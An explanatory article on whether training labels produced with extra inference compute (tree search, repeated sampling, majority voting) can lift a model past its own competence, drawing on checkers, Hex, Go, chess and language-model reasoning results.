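# Can labels made with extra inference compute train a model beyond its own competence?

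## What would it mean for a label to exceed the competence of its maker?

A label is the answer that a machine learning model is trained to give for an example, such as the best move in a game position, the solution to a mathematics problem, or a grade for an essay. Labels traditionally come from people or from records of what people did, but a model can also produce them. Many models that do poorly on a hard question at the first attempt do better when they have time to search through possible continuations, sample many answers and choose among them, or write out a long chain of reasoning. Developers can then use the better answers as labels to train the same model to give them at the first attempt.

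The *student* is the model being trained, and the *labeller* is whatever produces its labels. Here the labeller is usually the student itself, or a copy of it, running with much more *inference compute*, which is computation used for answering rather than training. *Amplification* makes a system stronger when it answers by giving it search, more samples or many calls to itself. *Distillation* trains a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower, stronger process. A developer can amplify a model, distil the result back into it and repeat this loop, in principle many times.

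Training a model on its own labels looks circular because the student and labeller share the same learned parameters. Anything the labels add must come from the extra computation or from an outside source used during it, such as the rules of a game, a program that checks answers, or a person. Without an outside source, the labels depend on the model's own outputs.

This matters for the oversight of AI systems because much of training still depends on human judgment, which has limits. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that people cannot keep pace with the scale and complexity of what models now produce, and that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors on tasks near or above expert difficulty. A developer whose staff cannot label what a model does needs another source of labels. One candidate is extra inference compute,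 which a safety proposal called iterated amplification builds on. But the same staff may not notice when those labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more prone to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

### Samuel's checkers program

An early example is Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, which described a program for the IBM 704 computer that learned to score positions better by comparing its scores with the results of its own lookahead. The program scored a position with a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces. To choose a move, it looked at least three moves ahead, and up to twenty where captures were pending. It scored the position at the end of each line of play and worked backwards, assuming each side would pick the move best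 for itself.

The program learned from the difference between a position's direct score and the score that lookahead returned at the program's next turn. If the lookahead score was higher, the program raised the weights of features that had counted in its favour and lowered the weights of those that had counted against it. In modern terms, the scoring formula was the student, and the same formula with lookahead was the labeller.

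Samuel called this circularity a "logical difficulty", since the formula could only be improved by measuring it against itself. The difficulty could be overcome because a crude score does less harm the further ahead the program applies it. A piece count may be little help in judging the current move but a good indication of who is winning several moves later.

A second problem was that a formula can agree perfectly with its own lookahead and still be worthless. Samuel's example was a program that counts the squares on the board. The count never changes, so lookahead always confirms it. To prevent this, Samuel set the weight on piece advantage by hand and did not let the learning procedure change it, which tied the formula to the aim of the game. The safeguard was partial, since the adjustable weights could in principle cancel the fixed one. After an erratic first series of 28 games, the program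 was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player".

Samuel also concluded that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better than the person who had programmed it. But this comparison with the programmer leaves open how well the trained program plays relative to what it could do before training.

### Three readings of "beyond its own competence"

The weakest claim is that a model has passed its *quick competence*, meaning how well it does in one fast attempt. The usual measure for a language model is pass@1, the share of problems it solves with a single sampled answer. For a game network, it is playing strength without search, normally on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A 200-point gap means the stronger player has roughly a 75% chance of winning, and every further 400 points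 multiplies the odds by ten.

Extra inference compute can lift a model far above what it can do when it answers quickly. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that one trained network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move to which it gave the highest probability, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search. Nobody can test such odds directly, but the version with search clearly makes better labels.

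Distillation can then carry much of this strength into the fast model. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a network to imitate a search program for the board game Hex that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. The finished network won 87 of 162 games against that program without doing any search, which is consistent with the two being equally strong. So a student can exceed its earlier competence at answering quickly whenever the labeller is better than the student's first guess and the student can learn to copy it. The gain is in speed, because the slower system could already play that well.

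A harder claim is that the student exceeds the starting model's *full-budget competence*, meaning how well that model does with all the inference compute the labeller uses. A lenient test gives the student and the starting model the same search budget, while a strict test gives search only to the starting model. A student is unlikely to pass the strict test after a single round of imitation because, as Anthony and colleagues point out, the labeller's strength sets an upper bound on the student in that round. To get further, the improved student has to make the next labeller stronger. This happened in their Hex experiments with expert iteration, a method that repeats search and imitation. Later networks without search comfortably beat earlier versions with search.

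Full-budget competence also depends on how the labeller picks its answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed a public log in which a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The model's most common answer was right on 45% of the problems, and at least one attempt was right on 88%. The full-budget figure for these samples is therefore 45% if the labeller takes the most common answer, or 88% if there is a way to recognise a right answer whenever one appears.

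That last figure is the model's *coverage*, or pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Exceeding coverage is the most demanding of the three claims, since it means solving problems that the starting model would not have solved even with many attempts and a perfect judge.

It is also the hardest to establish. A model that succeeds with probability p fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so a run of failures shows only that p is small. After 1,024 failures, p could still be as high as 0.3%. A model can also get the right answer by luck. Answers in the American contest AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) accordingly treats pass@k as only one practical measure of what a base model can reach.

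The evidence on language models is mixed. Most of it comes from reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program has confirmed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a pattern several groups have found, in which this training raises pass@1 while coverage at large k falls. Its explanation is that ordinary training of this type can exploit, preserve or destroy what the base model already contains, but cannot add to it.

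*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports less consistent results, using 1,024 samples per question. After training on mathematics, a Qwen model's coverage fell from 27 to 25 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and rose from 23 to 25 of the 30 in AIME 2025. On 377 programming problems, a version trained on mathematics and code lost 22 problems that the base model could solve and gained 12 that it could not. Some of these changes are probably noise, since before training the model had answered one of the two lost AIME problems correctly only three times and the other only once. If its success rate were still one in 1,024, it would fail all 1,024 attempts about 37% of the time; at three in 1,024, it would do so about 5% of the time.

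Coverage seems to grow more reliably when the model gets outside help during training. If every sample on a problem fails, they all earn the same reward, and training has nothing to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave enough guidance on a small number of problems at the edge of the model's ability for some attempts to succeed. Pass@256 improved more consistently than in training without the teacher.

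### One model, two labels

A small example separates the effect of extra compute from the effect of extra information. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and gives many different wrong answers the remaining 15% of the time. The developer wants a label for this question and has enough compute to sample the model several times.

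With a perfect checker, the developer needs only one right answer in the batch. Eight independent samples all miss with probability 0.6^8, or about 1.7%, so the checker finds a right answer about 98% of the time.

Without a checker, the developer can take the most common answer as the label. With many samples, the right answer's share settles near 40% and the leading wrong answer's share near 45%, so the wrong answer wins almost every time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the law of large numbers to prove that, in general, if some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote is right goes to zero as the number of samples grows.

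| Samples | Chance of a right label with a perfect checker | Chance of a right label by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 98% | 44% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4% |

The vote figures assume that a coin toss settles ties. Voting helps slightly at first, because the scattered answers become less likely to win. After that, every additional sample makes the label more likely to be wrong. Training on the checked label would move the student from 40% towards always being right on this question, whereas training on the label from a large vote would move it towards always being wrong, and its next round of votes would favour the wrong answer even more.

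The two methods draw the same samples and use nearly the same amount of compute, if the check takes little. At eight samples, the only difference is eight yes-or-no verdicts from a checker that does not share the model's mistakes. But the checker doesn't write answers, so if the model never produces the right answer to a question, the checker has no correct answer to accept.

Voting can still help. In the log that Bay and Yearick analysed, taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 27% to 45%. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but on many of the others its wrong answers varied enough that the right answer was still the most common. The 40/45/15 question belongs to a different group, where most of the mistakes are the same wrong answer. Whether a model can safely train on its own majority vote depends on how large that group is.

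The same gap is narrower in newer models. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) gave 150 recent competition problems to three open reasoning models and took 16 answers to each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge of those answers would have corrected fewer than half of the errors.

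Ma and Zhang also compared ways of correcting the vote. They drew eight further responses and changed the answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the responses were more reasoning from the same model, the answer almost never changed, and it never changed when seven or eight had to agree. When the model instead wrote programs and a computer ran them, requiring six to agree corrected 2.59 wrong answers per 100 cases and changed no right ones. The comparison does not isolate execution as the cause, but it fits the example, since more reasoning from the same model mostly repeated the earlier answer or failed to settle the matter, while a computation outside the model sometimes settled it.

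## Why can a tree search correct the network that guides it?

In a board game, the rules provide some of the reliable information that the perfect checker provided in the last example. A program that knows the rules can work out exactly which position follows a move and who has won a finished game, even if its neural network evaluates positions poorly. A tree search follows the network's preferred moves into later positions and compares the results with those of alternative moves. It often finds a better move than the network's first choice, even though nearly every judgment in the search came from the same network.

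### The policy improvement theorem

A *policy* gives a probability to each possible move in every position. Its *value* in a position s, v(s), is the average result if the player follows the policy from there, with results scored, for example, as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The value of a move, q(s, a), is the average result if the player makes move a in position s and then follows the policy.

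Now take a second policy, which gives move a the probability π′(a|s) and has value v′(s). The theorem has one condition:

Σₐ π′(a|s) q(s, a) ≥ v(s) in every position s.

If using the new policy for one move and then returning to the old one is never worse than using the old policy throughout, then using the new policy for the whole game is never worse either, so v′(s) ≥ v(s) in every position.

The proof replaces the old policy with the new one, one move at a time. By assumption, using the new policy for the first move and the old policy afterwards is at least as good as using the old policy throughout. The same assumption applies at the next position, so using the new policy for the first two moves is at least as good as using it for only the first. Repeating this for every later move shows that the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

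The condition only involves the old policy's values, so a weak player can improve without knowing what strong play looks like, by finding moves that would improve its results if it kept playing weakly afterwards. Always choosing the move with the highest q(s, a) satisfies the condition. With finitely many positions and moves, a program that alternates between computing its current policy's values and switching to the moves with the highest values will eventually reach an optimal policy.

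All of this assumes exact values, which real programs don't have. Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based Search*, define an improvement step by its effect when given the policy's true values, and leave approximating those values to a separate evaluation step. The theorem also assumes a fixed opponent. In self-play the opponent changes along with the player, and a better reply to one opponent can be worse against another, just as paper beats a player who favours rock but loses to one who favours scissors.

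### One simulation, step by step

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) estimates the values of moves by building a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program by Silver and colleagues, uses a single network to guide the search. For any position, the network returns a probability for each move and a value that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. The probabilities are the *prior*, which the search can revise.

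For every move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores the prior P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions that those visits reached. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)). Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant. The program does the same in each position it reaches until it arrives at a new one.
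2. Expansion: it adds the new position to the tree and stores the network's prior for each move there.
3. Evaluation: it takes the network's value for the new position or, if the game is over, the actual result.
4. Backup: it goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of each move and includes the new value in each average, reversing the sign whenever the turn changes.

The first term of the selection score favours moves that have led to good positions. The second favours moves with a high prior, but it shrinks for a given move each time the program tries that move. So the program tries a move with a high prior early, but keeps trying it only if the positions that follow look good.

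Suppose the network ranks highest a capture that loses a piece two moves later. Its evaluation of the current position may not account for the loss, but once the simulation has played those two moves, the piece is gone from the board and the network's value should reflect that. The capture's average value falls, and later simulations try other moves. Samuel's checkers program benefited in the same way from applying a crude score to positions further ahead.

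AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move during training, which took about 0.4 seconds. MuZero, a later program that learns its own model of the game instead of receiving the rules, used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

When the simulations end, the visit counts become a training label. The program gives each move a probability π(a) proportional to N(a)^(1/τ), where N(a) is its number of visits from the current position. At τ = 1 this is simply the move's share of the visits, and a smaller τ puts more weight on the most visited move. The program plays a move drawn from these probabilities, continues to the end of the game and records the result z as 1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

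(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²,

where p and v are the network's two outputs. The first term pulls the predicted value towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the third discourages large parameters. The two labels therefore have different sources. The move label depends heavily on the network's own value estimates, whereas the rules of the game decide z.

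### What the visit counts approximate

The designers of AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi, chose the selection formula by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Write P(a) and Q(a) for the prior and the average value of each move in the current position. The problem is to find the move probabilities y(a) that maximise

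Σₐ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P, y).

The first part is the expected value of the new policy y under the search's estimates. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior P, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P, y), which is zero when y equals P and grows as they differ more. The penalty's weight is λ = c√N / (A + N), where A is the number of possible moves and N the number of simulations. This weight falls roughly as 1/√N, so the prior has more influence at first and the value estimates have more later in the search.

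The exact solution is y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Grill and colleagues proved that each simulation goes to the move for which an extra visit would raise the objective fastest, and that this move's current share of the visits never exceeds its share in the exact solution. (Their shares include one extra visit for every move, to avoid division by zero.) If the exact solution stayed fixed during the search, each move's final share would be within (A − 1) / (A + N) of its share in the exact solution.

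With 800 simulations, that limit is 0.0025 for three moves and 0.31 for the 362 moves of full-size Go. A limit of 0.31 guarantees little, although the actual gap may be much smaller.

A small example shows how the label changes with the number of simulations. Suppose three moves have priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and estimated values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Let c be 1, let unvisited moves have a value of 0, and suppose further search doesn't change the estimates. The first four simulations go to the first move because of its high prior. The selection scores are then 0.38 for the first move and 0.40 for the second, so the fifth simulation tries the second.

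| Simulations | Probabilities in the label | Expected value if the estimates are right | Expected value if the second move is really worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior) | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.00, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.16, 0.81, 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 800 | 0.06, 0.93, 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The rows for 4 and 12 simulations come from applying the selection rule one visit at a time, and the last two rows use the exact solution. If the estimates are accurate, 12 simulations are enough to reverse the network's preference and nearly double the expected value, but the label after 4 simulations is worse than the prior it is supposed to correct.

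### Why a short search can make the policy worse

After four simulations, the visit counts contain no information about the second and third moves because the search has not tried them, yet the label gives both a probability of zero. Training on this label would teach the network to avoid a good move.

Grill and colleagues give two further reasons why visit counts make poor labels after a short search. After a simulation finds a promising line, it may take many more visits for the counts to reflect it. Counts are also whole numbers, so five simulations can only produce probabilities in steps of 20 percentage points. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with five simulations per move, they got most of their improvement by using the exact solution as the label instead of the visit counts.

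*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a natural shortcut, evaluating only the most probable moves, does worse than the network's own policy. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from these probabilities has an expected value of 0.2. A program limited to two evaluations that plays the better of the two most probable moves would always score 0, because it never evaluates the third.

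AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior during training so that the search tries moves the network rates poorly. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this can also make the policy worse by disturbing a prior that is already right. Their version, Gumbel AlphaZero, uses randomness in a way that preserves the network's preferences.

For each move, the program draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the network's logit for the move, which is the logarithm of its probability up to a constant. The move with the highest total is an exact random sample from the network's policy. Taking the n highest totals gives n different moves, and the program evaluates all of them. It then plays whichever of these has the highest

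g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a)),

where σ is any increasing function and the random numbers are the same as before.

This cannot do worse on average than the network alone. The n moves include the one the network would have sampled with the same random numbers, and adding σ(q(a)) can replace that move only with one whose value is at least as high. Averaged over the random numbers, the value of the final choice is therefore at least Σₐ π(a) q(a), the expected value of the network's policy π. This guarantee holds for any number of evaluations, but only if they are correct.

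In the three-move case, a sample of two different moves drawn this way includes the third move about 49% of the time. If the value term is large enough to decide the final choice, the expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

The training label also has to account for moves that the search has not tried, and programs assume different values for them. During the search, AlphaZero starts them at zero, while *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) starts them at the average value of the moves already tried, lowered in board games by one imaginary loss. Gumbel AlphaZero's label assigns each untried move the average value of the network's policy and makes each move's probability proportional to π(a) × exp(σ(value)). An untried move therefore becomes more likely if the moves the search tried turn out worse than average.

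If the program has evaluated only the first two moves in the same case, it has a value of 0 for both and assigns the third the policy's average value, 0.2. With σ set to four times the value, the third move's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.36. The label improves even though the search never evaluated the best move, to which visit counts would have given a probability of zero. However, the guarantee for this label also requires the policy's true average value, which the program estimates in practice.

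When there is time for more simulations, Gumbel AlphaZero samples a limited set of moves and divides its simulations equally among them. It then discards the worse half and repeats the process until one move remains. Danihelka and colleagues found that the method could learn from as few as two simulations for each move played, while AlphaZero's original rules work well with many simulations.

### When the value estimates are wrong

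The condition that evaluations be correct is hard to meet because they usually come from the network that the search is supposed to correct. The moves from the table show what happens when the evaluations are wrong. Their priors are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their estimated values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying each prior by exp(4 × value) gives 1.04, 1.48 and 0.22, and dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.38, 0.54 and 0.08. By the program's own estimates, the expected value has risen from 0.19 to 0.32.

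But suppose the second move is really worth 0. Then the true expected value is 0.09 under the prior and only 0.05 under the new label. The calculation is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one applies.

The label can help even if the estimates are inaccurate. With these probabilities, the new policy is better than the old one as long as the second move is really worth more than about 0.11, so the estimate of 0.5 could be nearly 0.4 too high. Whether the label helps depends mostly on whether the moves that gain probability are really better than those that lose it.

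If the mistake persists, repeating the procedure makes it worse. A second round that starts from the new probabilities and uses the same estimates raises the probability of the second move to 0.84 and lowers the true expected value to 0.02. Running more simulations has a similar effect, shown in the last column of the table, if they keep returning the same wrong estimate. A real search may do better because it reaches later positions where the mistake could be easier to see.

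The results of finished games provide another correction. As the policy plays the second move more often, more games contain it, and the rules determine how those games end. Training on these results should pull the estimate down from 0.5 towards 0. With the correct value, the next round would start to shift probability away from the second move, and the true expected value would rise from 0.05 to 0.07. This works only if the network plays the move often enough to collect results and the play that follows is good enough to make them informative.

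Staying close to the prior also limits the damage from a bad value estimate. In Go, Danihelka and colleagues multiplied the value estimates by at least 50, so the estimates could almost override the prior. In Atari games, they rescaled the values and used a multiplier of roughly 5. Performance got worse when they raised the multiplier in Beam Rider, a game whose screen does not show everything the player needs to know.

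*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) adjusts this caution for each move separately. The paper distinguishes raising the expected value according to the program's estimates, which it calls *greedification*, from raising the true value. Greedification is guaranteed to raise the true value only if the estimates are exact. The method multiplies the prior by exp(advantage / η), where a move's advantage is its estimated value minus the policy's average, and η is larger for moves with more uncertain estimates, so those estimates change the policy less.

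In the three-move example, the second move's estimated advantage is 0.31. If the program gives this estimate half the usual weight because it is doubtful, the new probabilities are about 0.51, 0.39 and 0.11. Halving the weight lowers the expected value from 0.32 to 0.27 if the estimate was right, and raises it from 0.05 to 0.07 if the move is worthless. In the second case, the label still makes the policy worse, but by less.

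Oren and colleagues tested the method in Gumbel AlphaZero on a 9×9 Go board. They treated a move's estimate as more reliable the more often the search had visited that move. After the same amount of training, their version averaged 107.8 Elo points more than the original. The lead grew to 277 points when they gave the network an extra output that predicts the value of each move separately. The original program got worse with this output, presumably because it could not give less weight to the less reliable predictions. These averages come from five training runs per version.

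The method assumes that the errors in its estimates are random and average out to zero. The proof that it converges to an optimal policy also requires the errors to shrink towards zero over time. If a network has seen a type of position many times and still consistently misjudges it, its errors satisfy neither assumption. More visits would then make the program more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

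*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* also gives a reason to search several moves ahead. If a program can change its policy only in a limited set of positions, it can find the best change by solving a smaller planning problem over those positions, using the old policy's true values for any position outside the set. The resulting policy is at least as good as one that chooses the best single move and then returns to the old policy. But this guarantee also depends on exact values at the edge of the set, where a real program uses its network's estimates.

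### Combining lookahead with value learning

A program can also use lookahead to improve its value estimates, but a common method of doing this can fail even when the lookahead is exact. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) studies programs that look h steps ahead to choose their actions. To update its estimate for a position, such a program follows its chosen actions for m steps, adds up the rewards and then adds its old estimate for the position it has reached. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step.

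A round of this can move the estimates further from the values of optimal play. Efroni and colleagues proved that the largest error after a round is at most (γ^m + γ^h) times the largest error before it, and they constructed an example with four positions where it is exactly that large. With γ = 0.9, two steps of lookahead and one step of reward, the factor is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the largest error can grow by 71% in one round.

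With these settings, the example has two options at the start. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 10. The second gives 1.9 immediately and nothing afterwards. The program currently estimates the value of the position after the second option as −10, but its true value is 0. All its other estimates, including the one for the starting position, are 0.

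Looking two steps ahead, the program finds that both options are worth 1.9. The first gives a reward of 1 and then a discounted reward of 0.9. The second gives a reward of 1.9 and leads to a position from which the program can move, for a reward of 0, to one it values at 0. If it breaks the tie in favour of the second, it updates its estimate for the starting position to 1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1. The correct value is 10, so the error grows from 10 to 17.1.

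The update used the estimate of −10 even though the search had already shown that it was wrong. Efroni and colleagues propose using the value that the search found for the next position instead, which is 0. The updated estimate is then 1.9, and the error falls to 8.1. In general, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ^h, whatever the value of m, so deeper lookahead gives faster convergence. The change adds very little computation, because the search has already computed the values it needs.

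The proof requires the program to start from suitable estimates, for example with every value set to the lowest possible. Efroni and colleagues experimented only on a toy problem, but they point to earlier chess programs that had successfully trained on values from the search, much as Samuel's checkers program did.

AlphaGo Zero avoids this particular failure differently, by training its value output on the result of the finished game, so no earlier estimate enters the value label.

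## How far did training on search results go in board games?

In 2017, two groups independently built programs that repeatedly searched with their current network and trained it on the results. Anthony and colleagues did this for Hex, and DeepMind did it for Go with AlphaGo Zero. The Hex group used roughly 100,000 times less computation for training, but it measured the steps of the loop separately, which makes it easier to see where the improvement came from.

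### Copying a search in Hex

Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the north and south edges, the other tries to connect the east and west edges, and only one of them can succeed. All the experiments used a 9×9 board. Each round of expert iteration had four steps:

1. The current network plays against itself to produce positions.
2. A search program analyses those positions, and its conclusions become the labels.
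3. A new network learns to predict the labels.
4. The search program starts using the new network to guide its simulations.

The first labeller had no network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and evaluated each new position by playing random moves until one side won. The information in the first labels therefore came almost entirely from the rules, which determine the legal moves and the winner.

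Anthony and colleagues first tested how well a network could copy this search. They collected 100,000 positions, each from a different game so that the examples would be independent. They trained one network on labels that gave only the move the search chose, and another on labels that gave each move's share of the 10,000 visits. The two networks had similar error rates when predicting the chosen move (47.0% and 47.7%), but the one trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger.

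The likely reason is that visit counts show which mistakes matter. If a search gives 5,100 visits to one move and 4,900 to another, a label that records only the top move marks the second as completely wrong, while a visit-count label gives the two nearly equal weight. A network trained on visit counts can concentrate on positions where one move is clearly better.

The next three batches of 100,000 positions came from games the network itself played, so the labels covered positions it was likely to reach. This added another 120 Elo points. The resulting network is the one described in the first section, which won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied.

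### How the student improved its labeller

The search then used the network to give likely moves a bonus, much like the one in AlphaGo Zero's selection score. With the same 10,000 simulations, this version won 97% of its games against the plain search.

Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, so the plain search could have run twice as many simulations in the same time. But with twice the simulations, the plain search won only 56% of games against itself with the original number, a gain of about 40 Elo points. Adding the network raised its strength by about 600 points.

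The loop surpassed its first labeller by combining the trained network with search. The network was only about as strong as the search it had copied, but the two together were much stronger than either alone. Training had condensed 400,000 separate searches into general estimates of which moves were plausible. A new search could start from those estimates and correct them by looking ahead.

Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a method that adjusts a network's move probabilities according to the results of its games, without any search. Both methods started from the same network and had access to the same rules. Over five training runs each, expert iteration learned stronger play faster, and its results varied little between runs. They attribute this to search, which covers several replies to each move and so makes the network less likely to learn plans that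 work only against its current opponent.

In a longer run, they gave the network a second output that predicted the winner. The labels for this output came from games that the network played without search, because playing enough games with search would have taken too much compute. The new output made the search considerably stronger, and the network soon improved as well. In this run, later networks passed the strict test from the first section by beating earlier versions of the search without using search.

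The finished program also played against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex used a hand-built theorem prover to discard provably inferior moves. The new program ran 10,000 simulations per move. It won 75.3% of games when MoHex ran the same number on its default settings, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. It won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and a solver for the endgame. In the last two matches, MoHex took more than six times as long per move as the new program.

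MoHex 2.0, which was about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board, was not available for the test. The program in *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) later beat it by 375 games to 273 on the 9×9 board, running 800 simulations per move against MoHex's 10,000. The program used expert iteration with a search that temporarily retrained part of the network during each game instead of building a tree.

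### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and trained on the two labels described in the last section, the search's visit counts and the game results. In its first run of about three days, it played 4.9 million games against itself.

After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best network so far, with both using search. It replaced the best network as the labeller only if it won more than 55% of the games. A network that was no better than the current labeller would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time.

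After three hours, the program played much like a human beginner, concentrating on capturing stones. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54% of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49% for the network trained on search results from self-play. But within the first 24 hours of training, the self-play program, using search, beat the player trained on human games.

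A second run lasted about 40 days and 29 million games, with a network twice as deep. In their *Nature* paper, Silver and colleagues reported these ratings, with five seconds per move for every program that searched:

| Player | Elo rating | Background |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | Played the move with the highest probability |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 |
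| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | Learned without human games |

The ratings take account of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo are unrealistically high. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games and had some handcrafted features. Their 327-point rating gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 87% for AlphaGo Zero, which won 89 out of 100 games in a separate match with more time per move.

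### The gap between the network and its own search

Search accounts for all of the 2,130-point gap between the first and last rows of the table, but even without search, the finished network was far stronger than the early versions that had labelled its training data. The first of these searched with random weights and could hardly play, whereas the finished network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan. With that difference in rating, it would be expected to win about 37% of games against AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, show an older search program, Crazy Stone, at roughly 1,900.

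But the network never caught up with its current labeller. Whenever it improved, the search that used it improved too.

The network was probably less than 2,130 points behind the searches that produced its labels. Those searches took about 0.4 seconds per move, while the rating of 5,185 comes from games with five seconds per move. With less time, the search would presumably have had a lower rating.

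The gap between the network and its search also lets the network keep learning from the move labels. If the network reproduced its search perfectly, those labels would teach it nothing new. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) makes the similar point that low-compute searches can produce many positions but little new information if they mostly choose the move the network already ranked first.

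In Hex, search added less to the network's playing strength as training went on. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues tested networks from three stages of one run, each with and without a tree search of 800 simulations. Search added 481 Elo points near the start, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end.

More training can also replace some of the search a program does when it plays. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 Hex networks of different sizes with the AlphaZero method. On a 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

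In chess, a network remained weaker than the search that labelled its data even though that search stayed fixed, so a changing labeller cannot be the only reason for such a gap. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 15.3 billion move evaluations from the chess program Stockfish, which spent 50 milliseconds on each. The network reached a rating of 2,299 without search, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled the data. The network was at a slight disadvantage because it saw only the current position, while Stockfish could also use the earlier moves to detect repetitions.

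The same tournament included two programs that had learned from their own searches:

| Program | Network's move probabilities only | With 400 simulations | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, trains on the same two targets, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes. Rating gains in chess are not directly comparable with the gain in Go, partly because frequent draws compress chess ratings.

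Part of the gap could arise because the network is trained to imitate a search but then has to play without one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) identifies two problems with this. First, visit counts are only a rough guide to the move that gives a player without search the best chance of winning. Second, the training positions come from games played with search, and a weaker player reaches different positions. Anthony and colleagues had dealt with the second problem in Hex by labelling positions from the network's own games.

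Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both by taking a strong Leela network, rated 2,374, and training it further on games it played against itself without search. Their highest-rated version gained only about 17 points, give or take 8. They chose it from many versions, so even this gain may be partly luck. The additional training was short, so the result does not rule out larger gains.

In their tests, the original network's second choice was the correct move in 71% of the chess puzzles it failed. A search that only compared the network's top two moves would have had a chance to correct most of these failures.

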